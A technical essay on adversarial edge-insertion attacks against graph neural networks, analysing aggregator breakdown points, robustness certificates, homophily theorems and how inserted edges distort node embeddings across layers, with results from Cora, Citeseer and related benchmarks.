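A large shift in the aggregator's output does not necessarily change the predicted class. In the example with two triangles, an inserted input of 400 would move the mean at v from 1 to about 101 but leave the class unchanged. The class changes only if the shift points towards another class and is large enough to cross the decision boundary, and later layers do not undo it.

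Nikolentzos and Skianis do connect the aggregator to a whole network, for networks that transform each vector, aggregate once and transform the result. With a mean, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of the two transformations. A small product therefore guarantees stability, but the true constant may be much lower than the product, so a large product does not prove fragility.

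Some of these networks have no Lipschitz constant under any of the three distances when they aggregate with a sum. The cause is the bias term, a constant vector that the first transformation adds to each input. Adding an all-zero vector contributes nothing to the matching distance, but the bias term can make that vector non-zero before the sum.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) presents a program that determines whether any allowed change to a graph would alter a trained network's prediction. In most cases a small budget of changes was enough for a successful attack, and networks that aggregate with a mean were more vulnerable than the other types tested. The mean, the sum and the maximum all have the same breakdown point, so it cannot explain a difference in vulnerability between them.

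### The objection that features are bounded

The main objection to this use of the breakdown point is that the vectors in a real graph are bounded, so an attacker who only inserts edges can never move an aggregator's output infinitely far. Under the literal definition, the mean never breaks down in that setting.

Davies and Gather (2005) point out that prior knowledge of the range of possible values makes a breakdown point of 1 attainable. One way to achieve this is to compute the mean and clip it to the known range. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, then so does the mean of any group of nodes, and the clipping never has any effect. The ordinary mean has the lowest possible breakdown point and the clipped mean has the highest, yet the two give the same first-layer output under every possible insertion. (The clipped mean can exceed one half because it is not translation-equivariant.)

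*Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) notes that breakdown also needs a different definition for correlations, because a correlation always lies between −1 and 1, so its bias can never exceed 2. For a node classifier, a natural substitute is the smallest number of inserted edges that changes the predicted class.

By that standard, the median may be no better than the mean. Suppose a node has three genuine inputs of 1, including its own, and the attacker inserts k inputs of −1. The model again classifies the node by the sign of the aggregate.

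| Inserted inputs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.14 | −1 |

The first two insertions move the mean toward zero and leave the median unchanged, but both are zero after the third and change sign after the fourth. The mean and median have the same sign for any number of inputs if every input is 1 or −1, because both take the sign of the majority.

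The comparison depends on how extreme the available inputs are relative to the genuine ones. As in the example with two triangles, the inserted values must outweigh the genuine total. If the n genuine inputs all equal a and the attacker can insert values down to −B, then k insertions turn the mean negative once kB > na. Put as a share of all inputs, the condition is

k/(n + k) > a/(a + B).

The right-hand side is one half if B equals a, and it approaches zero as B grows. A mean with bounded inputs can therefore behave like an estimator with a breakdown point anywhere between these two values. For a node with five genuine inputs, the attacker needs the following numbers of edges:

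| B/a | Edges to flip the mean | Edges to flip the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |

The median does better in these figures because all the genuine inputs agree. When they disagree, it can do worse than the mean. For example, the genuine inputs 1, 1, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2 have a mean of 0.34 and a median of 0.1. Inserting an input of −1 lowers the mean to about 0.12 but makes the median negative, at −0.05. An input of −0.3, which is not an outlier, would have the same effect on the median. The median's bias stays finite, as its breakdown point implies, but is still large enough to change the class.

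### How extreme real neighbours are

In defence of the breakdown argument, attackers can find inputs extreme enough to matter. In Cora they choose from more than 2,700 nodes. If the nodes' scores for some class followed a normal distribution, the highest would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Most genuine neighbours would score much closer to the average, and a typical node has only about four of them for the inserted neighbour to outweigh. Chen and colleagues found that one well-chosen edge per node changed the predicted class of roughly four in five nodes in Cora and Citeseer, which suggests that such inputs are often available.

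Robust aggregators also protect low-degree nodes less, because the breakdown point is a share of the inputs while the attacker's budget is a number of edges. A node with one neighbour aggregates two vectors, its own and its neighbour's. One inserted edge breaks the mean and two break the median, so even against the highest possible breakdown point, the attacker needs only one more edge. Geisler and colleagues add that a robust estimator may struggle to tell genuine inputs from outliers when it has so few inputs.

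Geisler and colleagues plotted how far a real attack can move one node's output. They applied Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, after training and plotted the second layer with 17, 29 and 50 inserted edges. With about 25% outliers, the output left the convex hull of the node's genuine inputs. Every inserted vector belonged to an existing node.

The 25% figure also gives a rough idea of how far away the outliers were. If a share ε of the inputs lies at distance R from the genuine mean, the mean shifts by εR. At 25% the shift is R/4, so for the mean to reach the edge of the hull, the outliers must be about four times as far from the genuine mean as the edge is in that direction, which is finite but still extreme. But the plot covers a single node chosen as an illustration, and even the smallest attack it shows inserts about three times as many edges as the average paper in these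 citation graphs has.

Geisler and colleagues also measured the bias of several aggregators, using 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. They placed all the outliers at one point, either 10 or 1,000 units from the centre, and increased the outliers' share of the data. They compared the medoid, which is the input with the smallest total distance to the others, with their own Soft Medoid, a weighted mean that gives less weight to inputs far from the rest. A temperature controls how sharply the weights fall with distance, and the Soft Medoid's breakdown point is about one half at every finite temperature.

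With outliers at 1,000, the Soft Medoid at high temperatures had a lower bias than the medoid. It gave the outliers almost no weight and so averaged the genuine points, whereas the medoid always returns a single input. With outliers at 10, the Soft Medoid at high temperatures could have a larger bias when the share of outliers was high, because closer outliers receive more weight. Aggregators with the same breakdown point therefore had different biases, and the better choice depended on how far away the outliers were. If 25% of the points were outliers, an ordinary mean would shift by about 250 with outliers at 1,000 and about 2.5 with outliers at 10.

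A breakdown point of one half guarantees that the bias is finite, but the limit on it may be too high to be useful. Geisler and colleagues' proof gives an explicit limit, which they describe as rather loose. Let M be the distance from the clean estimate to the farthest genuine vector. If an attacker replaces two of five inputs, the limit on the shift is 6M. Suppose the replacements also lie within M of the clean estimate, as they might when features are bounded. Each replacement then differs from the vector it replaces by at most 2M, so an ordinary mean of the five inputs moves by at most 4M/5. This is less than a seventh of the limit proved for the aggregator with the highest possible breakdown point.

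## Which inserted edges do the most damage

The citation networks Cora and Citeseer are small enough that Chen and colleagues could test every possible one-edge change at every node. They trained a two-layer GCN, kept its weights fixed, and recorded for each node whether any such change altered its predicted class. Because the search is exhaustive, it gives the exact worst case for one direct change and does not depend on the quality of an attack algorithm.

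| Change allowed | Nodes flipped, Cora | Nodes flipped, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 79.57% | 84.66% |
| One deletion | 14.26% | 13.77% |
| One insertion or one deletion | 79.57% | 84.66% |

The last row equals the first, so an insertion could flip every node that a deletion could flip. Having many neighbours of the same class did not always protect a node. In Cora, one change flipped a node that had 12 neighbours and the same class as every node within two hops.

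### Insertion against deletion

By the shift formulas, a deletion moves a mean far only if it removes an unusual neighbour. For example, the inputs 3, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 have a mean of 0.2, and removing the 3 changes it to −0.5. Nodes whose prediction depends on one such neighbour are probably a minority, which would be consistent with the 14% in the table.

The attacker also has far more insertions than deletions to choose from. In the largest component of Cora, a node with four neighbours has four possible deletions and 2,480 possible insertions. The most harmful insertion would therefore probably do more damage than the most harmful deletion, even if a typical insertion did no more harm than a typical deletion.

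Random insertions and random deletions seem to do about equal harm. Goel and Kanniainen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, randomly added or deleted edges in Cora and trained a GCN on the result. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 72.6% with 50% more edges, and to 72.7% with 50% fewer. The attacker's advantage from insertion therefore seems to come mostly from being able to choose the new neighbour.

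### What a certificate guarantees

A failed attack doesn't show that a node is safe. A certificate guarantees that no set of changes up to a given size, called the certified radius, can alter the node's prediction. For a GCN on Cora ML, Geisler and colleagues report an average certified radius of 0.25 insertions and 5.37 deletions.

These certificates come from randomised smoothing, which runs the GCN on 10,000 noisy copies of the graph and takes the majority vote as each node's prediction. If the vote is lopsided enough that a few changes to the original graph cannot overturn it, the node gets a certificate. A node without one may still be safe. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence and applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the GCN. The averages cover only the nodes that the vote classifies correctly.

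The two radii are on different scales because they depend on the noise. To certify deletions, Geisler and colleagues remove each edge with probability 0.4. To certify insertions, they add each missing edge with probability 0.001. A given missing edge therefore appears in only one noisy copy in a thousand, but it would appear in every copy if the attacker inserted it. The certificate must account for the possibility that the model assigns another class to the rare copies that contain the edge.

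These probabilities determine what share of the vote the predicted class needs. Certifying one insertion requires more than 99.95%. Certifying two would require 99.99995%, which is too high to establish with 10,000 copies. Certifying one deletion requires only 80%, and certifying five requires about 99.5%.

At these settings, a node's insertion radius can only be 0 or 1, whatever the model, so the average of 0.25 means that about a quarter of the correctly classified nodes are certified against one insertion. This is close to the fifth of Cora nodes that no single insertion flipped in Chen and colleagues' test, although the graph and the classifier differ. The gap between 0.25 and 5.37 is in the same direction as the difference found in the exhaustive test, but it exaggerates the size of that difference.

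### Random and chosen edges

Goel and Kanniainen increased the number of edges in Cora by half, giving each node about two random new neighbours, and their GCN's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. Chen and colleagues changed the predicted class of about four in five target nodes by adding one well-chosen edge for each. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues attacked one node at a time after training, whereas Goel and Kanniainen's model could adapt to the altered graph.

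Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, more closely compare several attacks that change up to 25% of a graph's edges before training. One attack inserts and deletes edges at random. DICE also picks its changes at random, but it inserts edges only between classes and deletes edges only within a class. Metattack uses gradients to choose changes that will do the most harm once the model has trained on them. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary GCN.

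| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 85.7% |
| Random | 77.6% | 70.4% | 84.1% |
| DICE | 76.2% | 67.7% | 81.7% |
| Metattack | 53.1% | 57.6% | 46.1% |

DICE does only slightly more damage than random changes, even though each of its changes reduces homophily. One reason is that most random insertions already join different classes. With seven equal-sized classes, about six in seven random edges do so.

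An optimised attack also does more damage than DICE when the edges are changed after training rather than before it (poisoning). Geisler and colleagues tested this on Cora ML with a GCN whose accuracy on the clean graph was about 82%. When they changed 25% of the edges, DICE reduced accuracy to 78.5%, while an attack that followed the gradients of a GCN reduced it to 61.9%.

In an optimised attack, the attacker chooses both the target nodes and their new neighbours. The attacker can add the allowed edges to nodes that have few links or lie close to a decision boundary, so not all of the attack's advantage comes from finding more extreme vectors.

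### Why attackers join dissimilar nodes

The farther a new vector is from the mean, the more it shifts the mean, so an attacker has reason to connect dissimilar nodes. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarial edges do tend to connect nodes whose features have little in common.

A simple defence relies on the same pattern by removing edges between nodes with a low Jaccard similarity, which for two papers is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, this filter raised accuracy on Cora under Metattack from 53.1% to 75.3%, so many of the harmful edges must have joined dissimilar papers. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments on Cora ML, accuracy rose only from 38.3% to 41.5%. Their filter removed only edges between papers with a similarity below 0.01, so many damaging edges evidently join papers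 that share some vocabulary. Dissimilarity is also not sufficient for an edge to do damage, because the new vector must point towards another class.

### A theorem for homophilous graphs

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove which direction of change is harmful in a simplified setting. They make these assumptions:

- The network has two layers, uses a mean with self-loops, and has no nonlinear functions. Its weights fit the training nodes perfectly and stay fixed during the attack.
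- The target and the nodes around it all have the same degree d.
- A node's features encode its class and nothing else, so all nodes in a class have identical features.
- Each node shares its class with a fraction h of its neighbours, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes.

Theorem 1 considers an attacker who makes one change to a graph with k classes and homophily h ≥ 1/k, meaning that linked nodes share a class at least as often as they would by chance. The loss rises as the target's score for its true class falls relative to the highest score for another class. A change raises the loss only if it increases heterophily, either by adding a link between classes or by removing a link within a class. A direct change raises the loss more than an indirect one.

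The reason is easiest to see by following the new neighbour u to the target v. In the first layer, v receives u's own features, and v's self-loop carries them through the second layer. In the second layer, v also receives u's first-layer embedding, which averages u's features with those of its neighbours. Rearranging the terms in the proof shows that the support u brings for its own class has the same sign as

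1/(d + 1) + (1 + c·d_u)/(d_u + 1), with c = (hk − 1)/(k − 1),

where d_u is the degree of u. The first term comes from u's own features and the second from its embedding. The constant c is 1 if all neighbours share a class, 0 if they mix at random, and negative if they share a class less often than that.

On a homophilous graph, c is at least 0 and both terms are positive. The new neighbour therefore always moves the target's prediction toward its own class, which does harm only if that is the wrong class for the target. An indirect insertion has a weaker effect because it reaches the target along only one of these routes.

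The proof leaves out that, with a real mean, an inserted edge also reduces the weights of the existing neighbours. Zhu and colleagues point out that the converse of the theorem does not hold, because an edge can reduce homophily without being an effective attack. The results for DICE are consistent with that.

### When a link within the class does harm

On a heterophilous graph, most of u's neighbours belong to other classes, so u's embedding may be evidence against u's own class. If this evidence outweighs u's own features, the sum above becomes negative and an edge to a node of the *same* class harms the target.

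Suppose there are two classes and no edge joins nodes of the same class, so c = −1. If v and u each have four neighbours, the sum is 1/5 + (1 − 4)/5 = −0.4, so the attacker should connect v to a node of v's own class. If u has only one neighbour, the sum is 1/5 + 0 = 0.2, so the attacker should choose a node of the other class as usual.

Theorem 2 gives the general conditions. If the target has at most k − 2 neighbours, only changes that increase heterophily raise the loss. The same holds for a target with more neighbours, as long as

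d_u < (d + 2)(k − 1)/(d − k + 2).

The harmful direction reverses only if d_u reaches this threshold and h is low enough. The limit on h depends on both degrees and is always below 1/k.

The reversal requires well-connected nodes. Zhu and colleagues test a patent network, Snap Patents, with five classes and h = 0.134. By their formula, the reversal would happen to a target with 20 neighbours only if its new neighbour had at least 31 neighbours. The average node in the network has about five.

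They then ran Nettack with a budget of one edge per target on this network, on a Facebook network called FB100, and on three citation networks. They examined the effective attacks on nodes that a GCN had classified correctly.

| Graph | Effective attacks | Insertions | Joined different true classes | Joined different predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
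| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap Patents | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |

On the citation networks, every change increased heterophily, as Theorem 1 predicts. On FB100 and Snap Patents, almost every new neighbour had only one or two links and none had more than five. Theorem 2 also implies that the attacker should choose a node of another class when degrees are this low.

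Many of the edges inserted in FB100 and Snap Patents joined nodes with the same true class. In every such case, the GCN had misclassified the new neighbour on the clean graph. Predicted classes described the attacks better than true classes did, presumably because predictions reflect the vectors that the network combines. This evidence is somewhat circular, since Nettack selects edges by their effect on a similar model's predictions.

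### Measuring the influence of single edges

Nettack shows only the edges that an attacker prefers. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of inserting or deleting any edge without retraining the model each time. Like the influence function of robust statistics, the method takes a derivative with respect to the weight of a single piece of data, in this case an edge.

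The estimate has two parts. One is the change in the learned weights that follows from training on the altered graph. The other is the change in message passing with the weights held fixed. For an inserted edge between u and v, the second part is

∂f/∂A_uv + ∂f/∂A_vu,

where f is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on held-out nodes. On Cora, the two parts were similar in size but only weakly correlated. An edge that badly distorts message passing may therefore have little effect on training, and the reverse, so results from poisoning attacks are an imperfect guide to the aggregator.

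Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with the actual effect of editing an edge and fine-tuning the model, and found correlations of up to 0.95. The estimates became less accurate with more edits, but the correlation was still 0.84 for 100 simultaneous insertions on Cora.

Heo and colleagues then compared the average influence of edges within and between classes on three homophilous citation networks and three heterophilous graphs (Chameleon, Actor and Squirrel). On both kinds of graph, inserting an edge within a class was better for a GCN than inserting one between classes, and the reverse was true for deletions. They attribute this to the GCN itself, which works best when neighbours share a class.

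These averages describe typical edges, but an attacker would look for the most harmful ones. When Heo and colleagues changed the 5% of edges with the most harmful estimated influence, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 65.1% on Citeseer and from 81.0% to 78.4% on Cora. DICE lowered accuracy only to 68.1% on Citeseer and 80.0% on Cora.

### Weight and direction

In a single layer, the damage from an inserted edge depends on both the weight of the new vector and how strongly that vector points towards the wrong class. A recent theorem on feature attacks has a similar structure. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who changes the features of nodes and leaves the edges alone. For a GCN without its nonlinear functions, they prove that the change with the largest effect on the output is

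ΔX = √γ · s wᵀ,

where γ limits the total squared change. The vector s gives each node's share of the change and depends only on the graph. The vector w gives the direction of the change in feature space and depends only on the learned weights. Replacing either vector with a random one reduced the damage by a factor of four to five on graphs with continuous features.

The entries of s are proportional to the square root of the degree, so the best feature attack makes its largest changes at well-connected nodes, which pass them on to many others. By contrast, an attacker who inserts an edge to flip one target's prediction needs only a large weight at that target, so in a GCN new neighbours with few links work better.

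The theorem therefore supports the idea of a product only by analogy. It also measures the total shift in the output across the graph, which is different from flipping a class. Fang and colleagues apply the idea to edges more directly, scoring inserted edges by a product of weight and dissimilarity.

### Is homophily a rival explanation?

One possible explanation for the success of structure attacks is that a GCN relies on neighbours sharing a class, and the attacker breaks that pattern. This explanation does not involve outliers, and it correctly predicts that cross-class insertions are the harmful ones on citation networks. It also gives the direction of the damage, which a vector's distance from the others does not show.

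But the two explanations describe largely the same mechanism. The homophily account replaces each neighbour's vector with a 1 if the neighbour belongs to the node's class and a 0 if it doesn't. The mean of these values is the share of neighbours in the node's class, and inserting a cross-class edge lowers it just as an outlier shifts the mean of the vectors. Zhu and colleagues' theorems cannot separate the two explanations because they assume that all nodes in a class have identical features, which means that only a node from another class can be an outlier.

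Experiments can separate them, because real nodes in the same class differ. The Cora node with 12 neighbours is a useful case. After one cross-class insertion, 12 of its 13 neighbours would still share its class, so a count of classes gives little reason for the prediction to change. The new vector must have far more effect than a typical neighbour. If the 12 original neighbours had four links each and the new one had a single link before the attack, a single GCN layer would change class only if the new vector scored nearly ten times as strongly against the class as an average genuine input scored for it. (A second layer gives the new neighbour another route to the target, so the real requirement may be lower.)

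Jia and colleagues' defence provides further evidence, because it detects harmful edges without knowing the true classes. It clusters nodes by their aggregated features, measures how hard the cluster labels are to fit from those features, and removes the edges whose deletion would change this measure most. On Cora under Metattack, this raised a GCN's accuracy from about 52% to 80.3% with two clusters and 79.9% with thirty, although the graph has seven classes. The clusters still overlap with the papers' topics, so the test does not remove class information entirely, but it suggests that the feature vectors alone can identify many of the most damaging edges.

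## How the distortion passes from one layer to the next

The network uses an inserted edge in every layer. In a two-layer GCN, the first layer adds the new neighbour's features to the target's input, and the second adds the new neighbour's embedding. By then, the embeddings at both ends of the edge have already changed, so the second shift differs from the first. The target also begins to distort its original neighbours, which pass some of that distortion back in any later layers.

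### Carried and fresh error

Let Â now stand for the matrix that a layer multiplies by, whichever aggregator it uses. For a GCN this is the normalised matrix from before. For a sum it is A + I, and for a mean it is A + I with each row divided by its total. The attack changes Â to Â + E, so E contains the weight of the new connection and any changes to the old weights. If H holds the clean embeddings that enter a layer and H′ holds the embeddings in the attacked graph, the aggregator's output changes by

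(Â + E)H′ − ÂH = (Â + E)(H′ − H) + EH.

The term (Â + E)(H′ − H) is the carried error, which comes from distortion already in the embeddings. The term EH is the fresh error, which the layer would produce even if the embeddings it received were undistorted. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, use this split to bound the change in a GCN's output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, also separate perturbation in the operator from perturbation passed on by the previous layer.

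In the first layer, H and H′ are both the feature matrix, so all the error is new. With an inserted edge, each later layer adds new error and also carries forward the error from earlier layers. If an attacker alters features instead of edges, E is zero and every layer only carries the original change forward.

There is more than one way to divide the total. For following a single node by hand, it is easier to separate what arrives over the inserted edge from what arrives over the old ones. If v has n inputs before the attack, with clean mean m, its mean shifts by

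Σ_j (h′_j − h_j)/(n + 1) + (x′ − m)/(n + 1),

where j runs over the n old inputs and x′ is the new neighbour's embedding in the attacked graph. The second term is the one-layer formula with x′ in place of x. The example below counts the first term as carried and the second as fresh.

### The example at layers two and three

In the six-node example, v, a and b have the feature 1; u, w1 and w2 have the feature −4; and the attacker adds an edge between v and u. Suppose the network stacks several mean layers with no weights or nonlinear functions between them. In the clean graph, the nodes in each triangle have the same feature, so averaging leaves v at 1 and u at −4 in every layer. In the attacked graph, the values are as follows:

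| Layer | v | a and b | u | w1 and w2 | Carried error at v | Fresh error at v | Total shift at v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 1 | −2.75 | −4 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.58 | −2.75 | −3.58 | −0.3125 | −0.9375 | −1.25 |
| 3 | −0.46 | 0.31 | −2.54 | −3.31 | −0.52 | −0.94 | −1.46 |

In layer 2, v's own embedding is already 1.25 too low and makes up a quarter of its input, which gives a carried error of −0.3125. The inserted edge now brings −2.75 instead of −4, because layer 1 moved u's embedding towards v's, so the fresh error is only (−2.75 − 1)/4 = −0.9375. The two errors add up to −1.25, the same shift as in layer 1. Under the matrix split above, all of this shift counts as fresh, because the errors carried from v and u are equal and opposite and have equal weight in v's update, so they cancel.

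The attacker did not modify a or b, and both keep the value 1 in layer 1. In layer 2 they average v's distorted embedding with two clean ones and fall to 0.58. In layer 3 v aggregates these lowered values, which enlarges its carried error to −0.52, while the fresh error stays at −0.94. Geisler and colleagues describe distorted aggregations as accumulating over the layers. In this example, the distortion reaches all six nodes by layer 2, but v's shift does not grow until layer 3.

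A GCN gives almost the same values in layer 2, with −0.26 at v and 0.59 at a and b.

The fresh error stays large because u has neighbours like itself. In each layer, w1 and w2 pull u back towards −4, so u keeps sending v an outlying vector. If u had no neighbours before the attack, it would rise to −1.5 in layer 1, and v would recover to 0.06 in layer 2 and regain its class. With w1 as its only original neighbour, u would rise less, and v would stay slightly negative, at −0.15. Homophily therefore helps the attacker here because it keeps u's embedding typical of the wrong class.

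Geisler and colleagues' plot of an attacked node in a trained GCN shows the same persistence. The inserted vectors still form a tight cluster in the second layer's inputs, after the first layer has averaged each inserted neighbour with its own neighbours.

The distortion can survive the ReLU that real networks apply between layers. With a single coordinate, as in the example, ReLU would replace the negative values at v and u with zero after layer 1, and v would have the value 0.5 after layer 2. But a network can store evidence for the two classes in separate coordinates, one holding h and the other −h. ReLU then sets one of them to zero and leaves their difference equal to h. After layer 2 the two coordinates at v are 0.5 and 0.75, and their difference is −0.25, as in the linear network.

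### Counting walks across the inserted edge

For two linear layers, the total change in the operator is

(Â + E)² − Â² = ÂE + EÂ + E².

The right factor acts in layer 1 and the left factor in layer 2. In ÂE, the attack alters the first layer and the original connections carry the error through the second. In EÂ, the first layer uses the original connections and the attack alters the second. In E², the changed connections act in both layers.

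Each product can also be read as a set of walks. A walk is a sequence of steps along edges, and a step along a self-loop stays in place. The entry of Â² for v and y is the sum of the weights of all two-step walks from v to y, where a walk's weight is the product of its edge weights. Information travels from y to v, so the first step from v corresponds to the last layer.

The sum gives the simplest case, because E then has only two non-zero entries, a 1 for each direction of the inserted edge. These are the contributions to v after two layers:

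- ÂE gives the walk that stays at v and then crosses to u. It contributes −4.
- EÂ gives three walks that cross to u and then end at u, w1 or w2. They contribute −12.
- E² gives the walk that crosses to u and returns to v. It contributes +1.

The total is −15. With mean aggregation, E also includes the drop in each old weight at v from 1/3 to 1/4, so its terms do not correspond to single crossings. The terms are −0.42, −1.25 and +0.42, which add up to −1.25.

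For L layers, expanding (Â + E)^L gives every sequence of L factors in which each is either Â or E. All but one of these 2^L sequences contain E at least once. Three layers give seven such terms, of which three use the change once, three use it twice and one uses it three times. They can be grouped by the earliest layer in which the change acts:

(Â + E)^L − Â^L = Σ_{k=1}^{L} (Â + E)^{L−k} E Â^{k−1}.

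In an L-layer linear network, the final error is a sum with one term for each layer. The term for layer k is the error that layer makes when its input embeddings are clean, carried through the remaining L − k layers of the attacked graph.

Zügner and colleagues rely on a similar count to make Nettack fast. For two different nodes i and j, with degrees d that include the self-loop, they write the entry of Â² as

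[Â²]_ij = (1/√(d_i d_j)) · ( A_ij/d_i + A_ij/d_j + Σ_k A_ik A_kj/d_k ).

The first two terms represent walks that stay once and move once, and the sum represents walks through a third node k. When one edge changes, only a few of these terms change, so the attack can update each entry in constant time instead of recomputing the whole matrix. An inserted edge at k also raises d_k, so the normalisation weakens every existing two-step route through k, even between nodes that the new edge doesn't touch.

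### Why the sum shifts so much further

With sum aggregation, v's value in the clean graph triples in each layer because v adds three equal inputs. The table compares these values with those in the attacked graph and gives the number of walks from v that cross the inserted edge.

| Layer | Clean value at v | Attacked value at v | Shift | Walks crossing once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
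| 1 | 3 | −1 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −6 | −15 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | −32 | −59 | 15 | 5 | 1 |

A walk that crosses the inserted edge an odd number of times ends in the other triangle and contributes −4, while one that crosses it twice returns to v's triangle and contributes 1. In layer 3, there are 16 walks of the first kind and 5 of the second, so together they contribute 16 × (−4) + 5 = −59.

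The shift grows from −4 to −59 mostly because all the values grow. As a multiple of the clean value, it is −1.33, −1.67 and −2.19 in the three layers, compared with −1.25, −1.25 and −1.46 under the mean. A weight of 1/3 in each layer would keep the clean values at 1, so the shifts would equal the first set of multiples.

The remaining difference comes from how the aggregators weight walks. A sum counts every walk equally, and the inserted edge puts more walks through v and u than through the other nodes. A mean divides by the number of inputs at each step, so a step from v or u has a weight of 1/4 and a step from any other node has a weight of 1/3. This reduces the weight of walks that use the inserted edge. A mean also stays within the range of the original features, so its shift at v cannot exceed 5.

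Zhang and colleagues measured a similar contrast between a GCN and a simplified version of GIN, a network that aggregates with a sum, when they changed 1,000 edges in Cora after training. They calculated the square root of the total squared change in all the embeddings. Random edge changes gave 93 for the GCN and 974 for GIN, while changes chosen to move the embeddings gave 106 for the GCN and 43,565 for GIN. The researchers did not divide these figures by the size of the clean embeddings, so the gap includes the sum's larger scale.

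A larger shift did not always reduce accuracy more. GIN's accuracy was 74.9% on the clean graph. Another attack in the same experiment moved GIN's embeddings about 17 times as far as random changes did, yet accuracy was 73.8% after that attack and 71.8% after the random changes. However, the attack that caused the largest shift reduced accuracy to 56.7%.

### How an edge elsewhere reaches the target

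Carried error alone is enough for an indirect attack. Suppose the attacker joins u to a instead of v. In layer 1, a falls to −0.25, while v still averages three clean inputs and does not move. In layer 2, v averages 1, −0.25 and 1, so it falls to 0.58, a shift of −0.42. A one-layer network with a mean would be immune to this edge. (In a GCN, v would already move slightly in layer 1, to 0.96, because the edge changes the degree of a.)

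The edge affects v much less than a direct one, and v keeps its class. It would flip v in two layers only if the nodes in the other triangle had a feature below −11, compared with −3 for the direct edge. With the feature at −4, the attacker would have to insert three edges that avoid v. For example, two edges from a and one from b into the other triangle bring a to −1 and b to −0.25. The value at v is then (1 − 1 − 0.25)/3, or about −0.08.

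Chen and colleagues explain indirect attacks as "cascading failures", in which the inserted edge first breaks the embeddings of the target's neighbours, and these embeddings then distort the target's own aggregation. They again attribute this to the low breakdown point of the weighted mean.

The example follows this order of events, but the damage shrinks as it travels, although the word "cascade" could suggest that it grows. Node a shifts by 1.25 and v by only a third of that. The breakdown point does not capture this weakening, because a third of an unlimited error is still unlimited. By that measure, one edge at a neighbour breaks a two-layer mean network as completely as one edge at the target. The difference between direct and indirect attacks appears only when the vectors are finite, and it is consistent with the theorem by Zhu and colleagues that direct changes do more harm.

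It is also large in experiments. Zügner and colleagues let Nettack make up to d + 2 changes to edges and features, where d is the target's degree, and then retrained the GCN. In the indirect version, the attacker controlled five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. Zügner and colleagues also tested adding random edges from the target to nodes of other classes. The table shows the share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly.

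| Attack | Cora ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Direct, chosen by Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Direct, random nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Indirect, chosen by Nettack | 67% | 62% | 86% |

On all three graphs, carefully chosen indirect changes did less damage than random direct insertions. The indirect attack was weakest on the network of political blogs, where the average node has about 27 neighbours. Five neighbours controlled by the attacker would supply only a small part of that node's input, whereas the average node in Cora ML has fewer than six neighbours.

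*Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) found the same ordering for attackers who create new nodes. Their attacks were much less successful when the new nodes could not link to the target. But distance protects the target less when an attacker can tamper with a node itself. *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports success rates of up to 99% from poisoning a single well-chosen node two hops from the target. This rate does not apply to inserted edges, because an attacker who can only join existing nodes has fewer options.

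### Influence as a random walk

How much carried error reaches a node depends on the routes to it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, measure this with an influence score. For nodes x and y in a network with k layers, the score is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of

∂h_x⁽ᵏ⁾ / ∂h_y⁽⁰⁾,

the matrix of derivatives of x's final embedding with respect to y's features. Dividing the score by its total over all nodes y gives the influence distribution of x, which describes how x's sensitivity is shared among the nodes.

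Their main theorem is that, in networks that aggregate with a mean, the influence distribution of x equals, in expectation, the distribution of a k-step random walk from x. At each step, the walker is equally likely to stay in place or move to any given neighbour.

The proof applies the chain rule, which splits the derivative into one term for every k-step walk from x to y. Each term contains the learned weights, a factor of 0 or 1 for each ReLU, and the aggregator's weights along the walk. Xu and colleagues assume that ReLU leaves every path through the network active with the same probability. In expectation, the learned weights and the ReLU factors then contribute the same factor to every term, and it cancels in the division. This leaves the product of the aggregator's weights along each walk, which is the probability of that walk.

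The assumption simplifies a trained network considerably, because whether a ReLU is active depends on its inputs. Xu and colleagues still found that influence maps in trained GCNs resembled the random-walk distributions.

In a GCN, the weight of each walk from x to y, before normalisation, is its random-walk probability multiplied by √(d_x/d_y), with self-loops counted in the degrees. The difference is small if x and y have similar degrees. But if d_x is 4 and d_y is 64, y has only a quarter of the influence it would have under mean aggregation.

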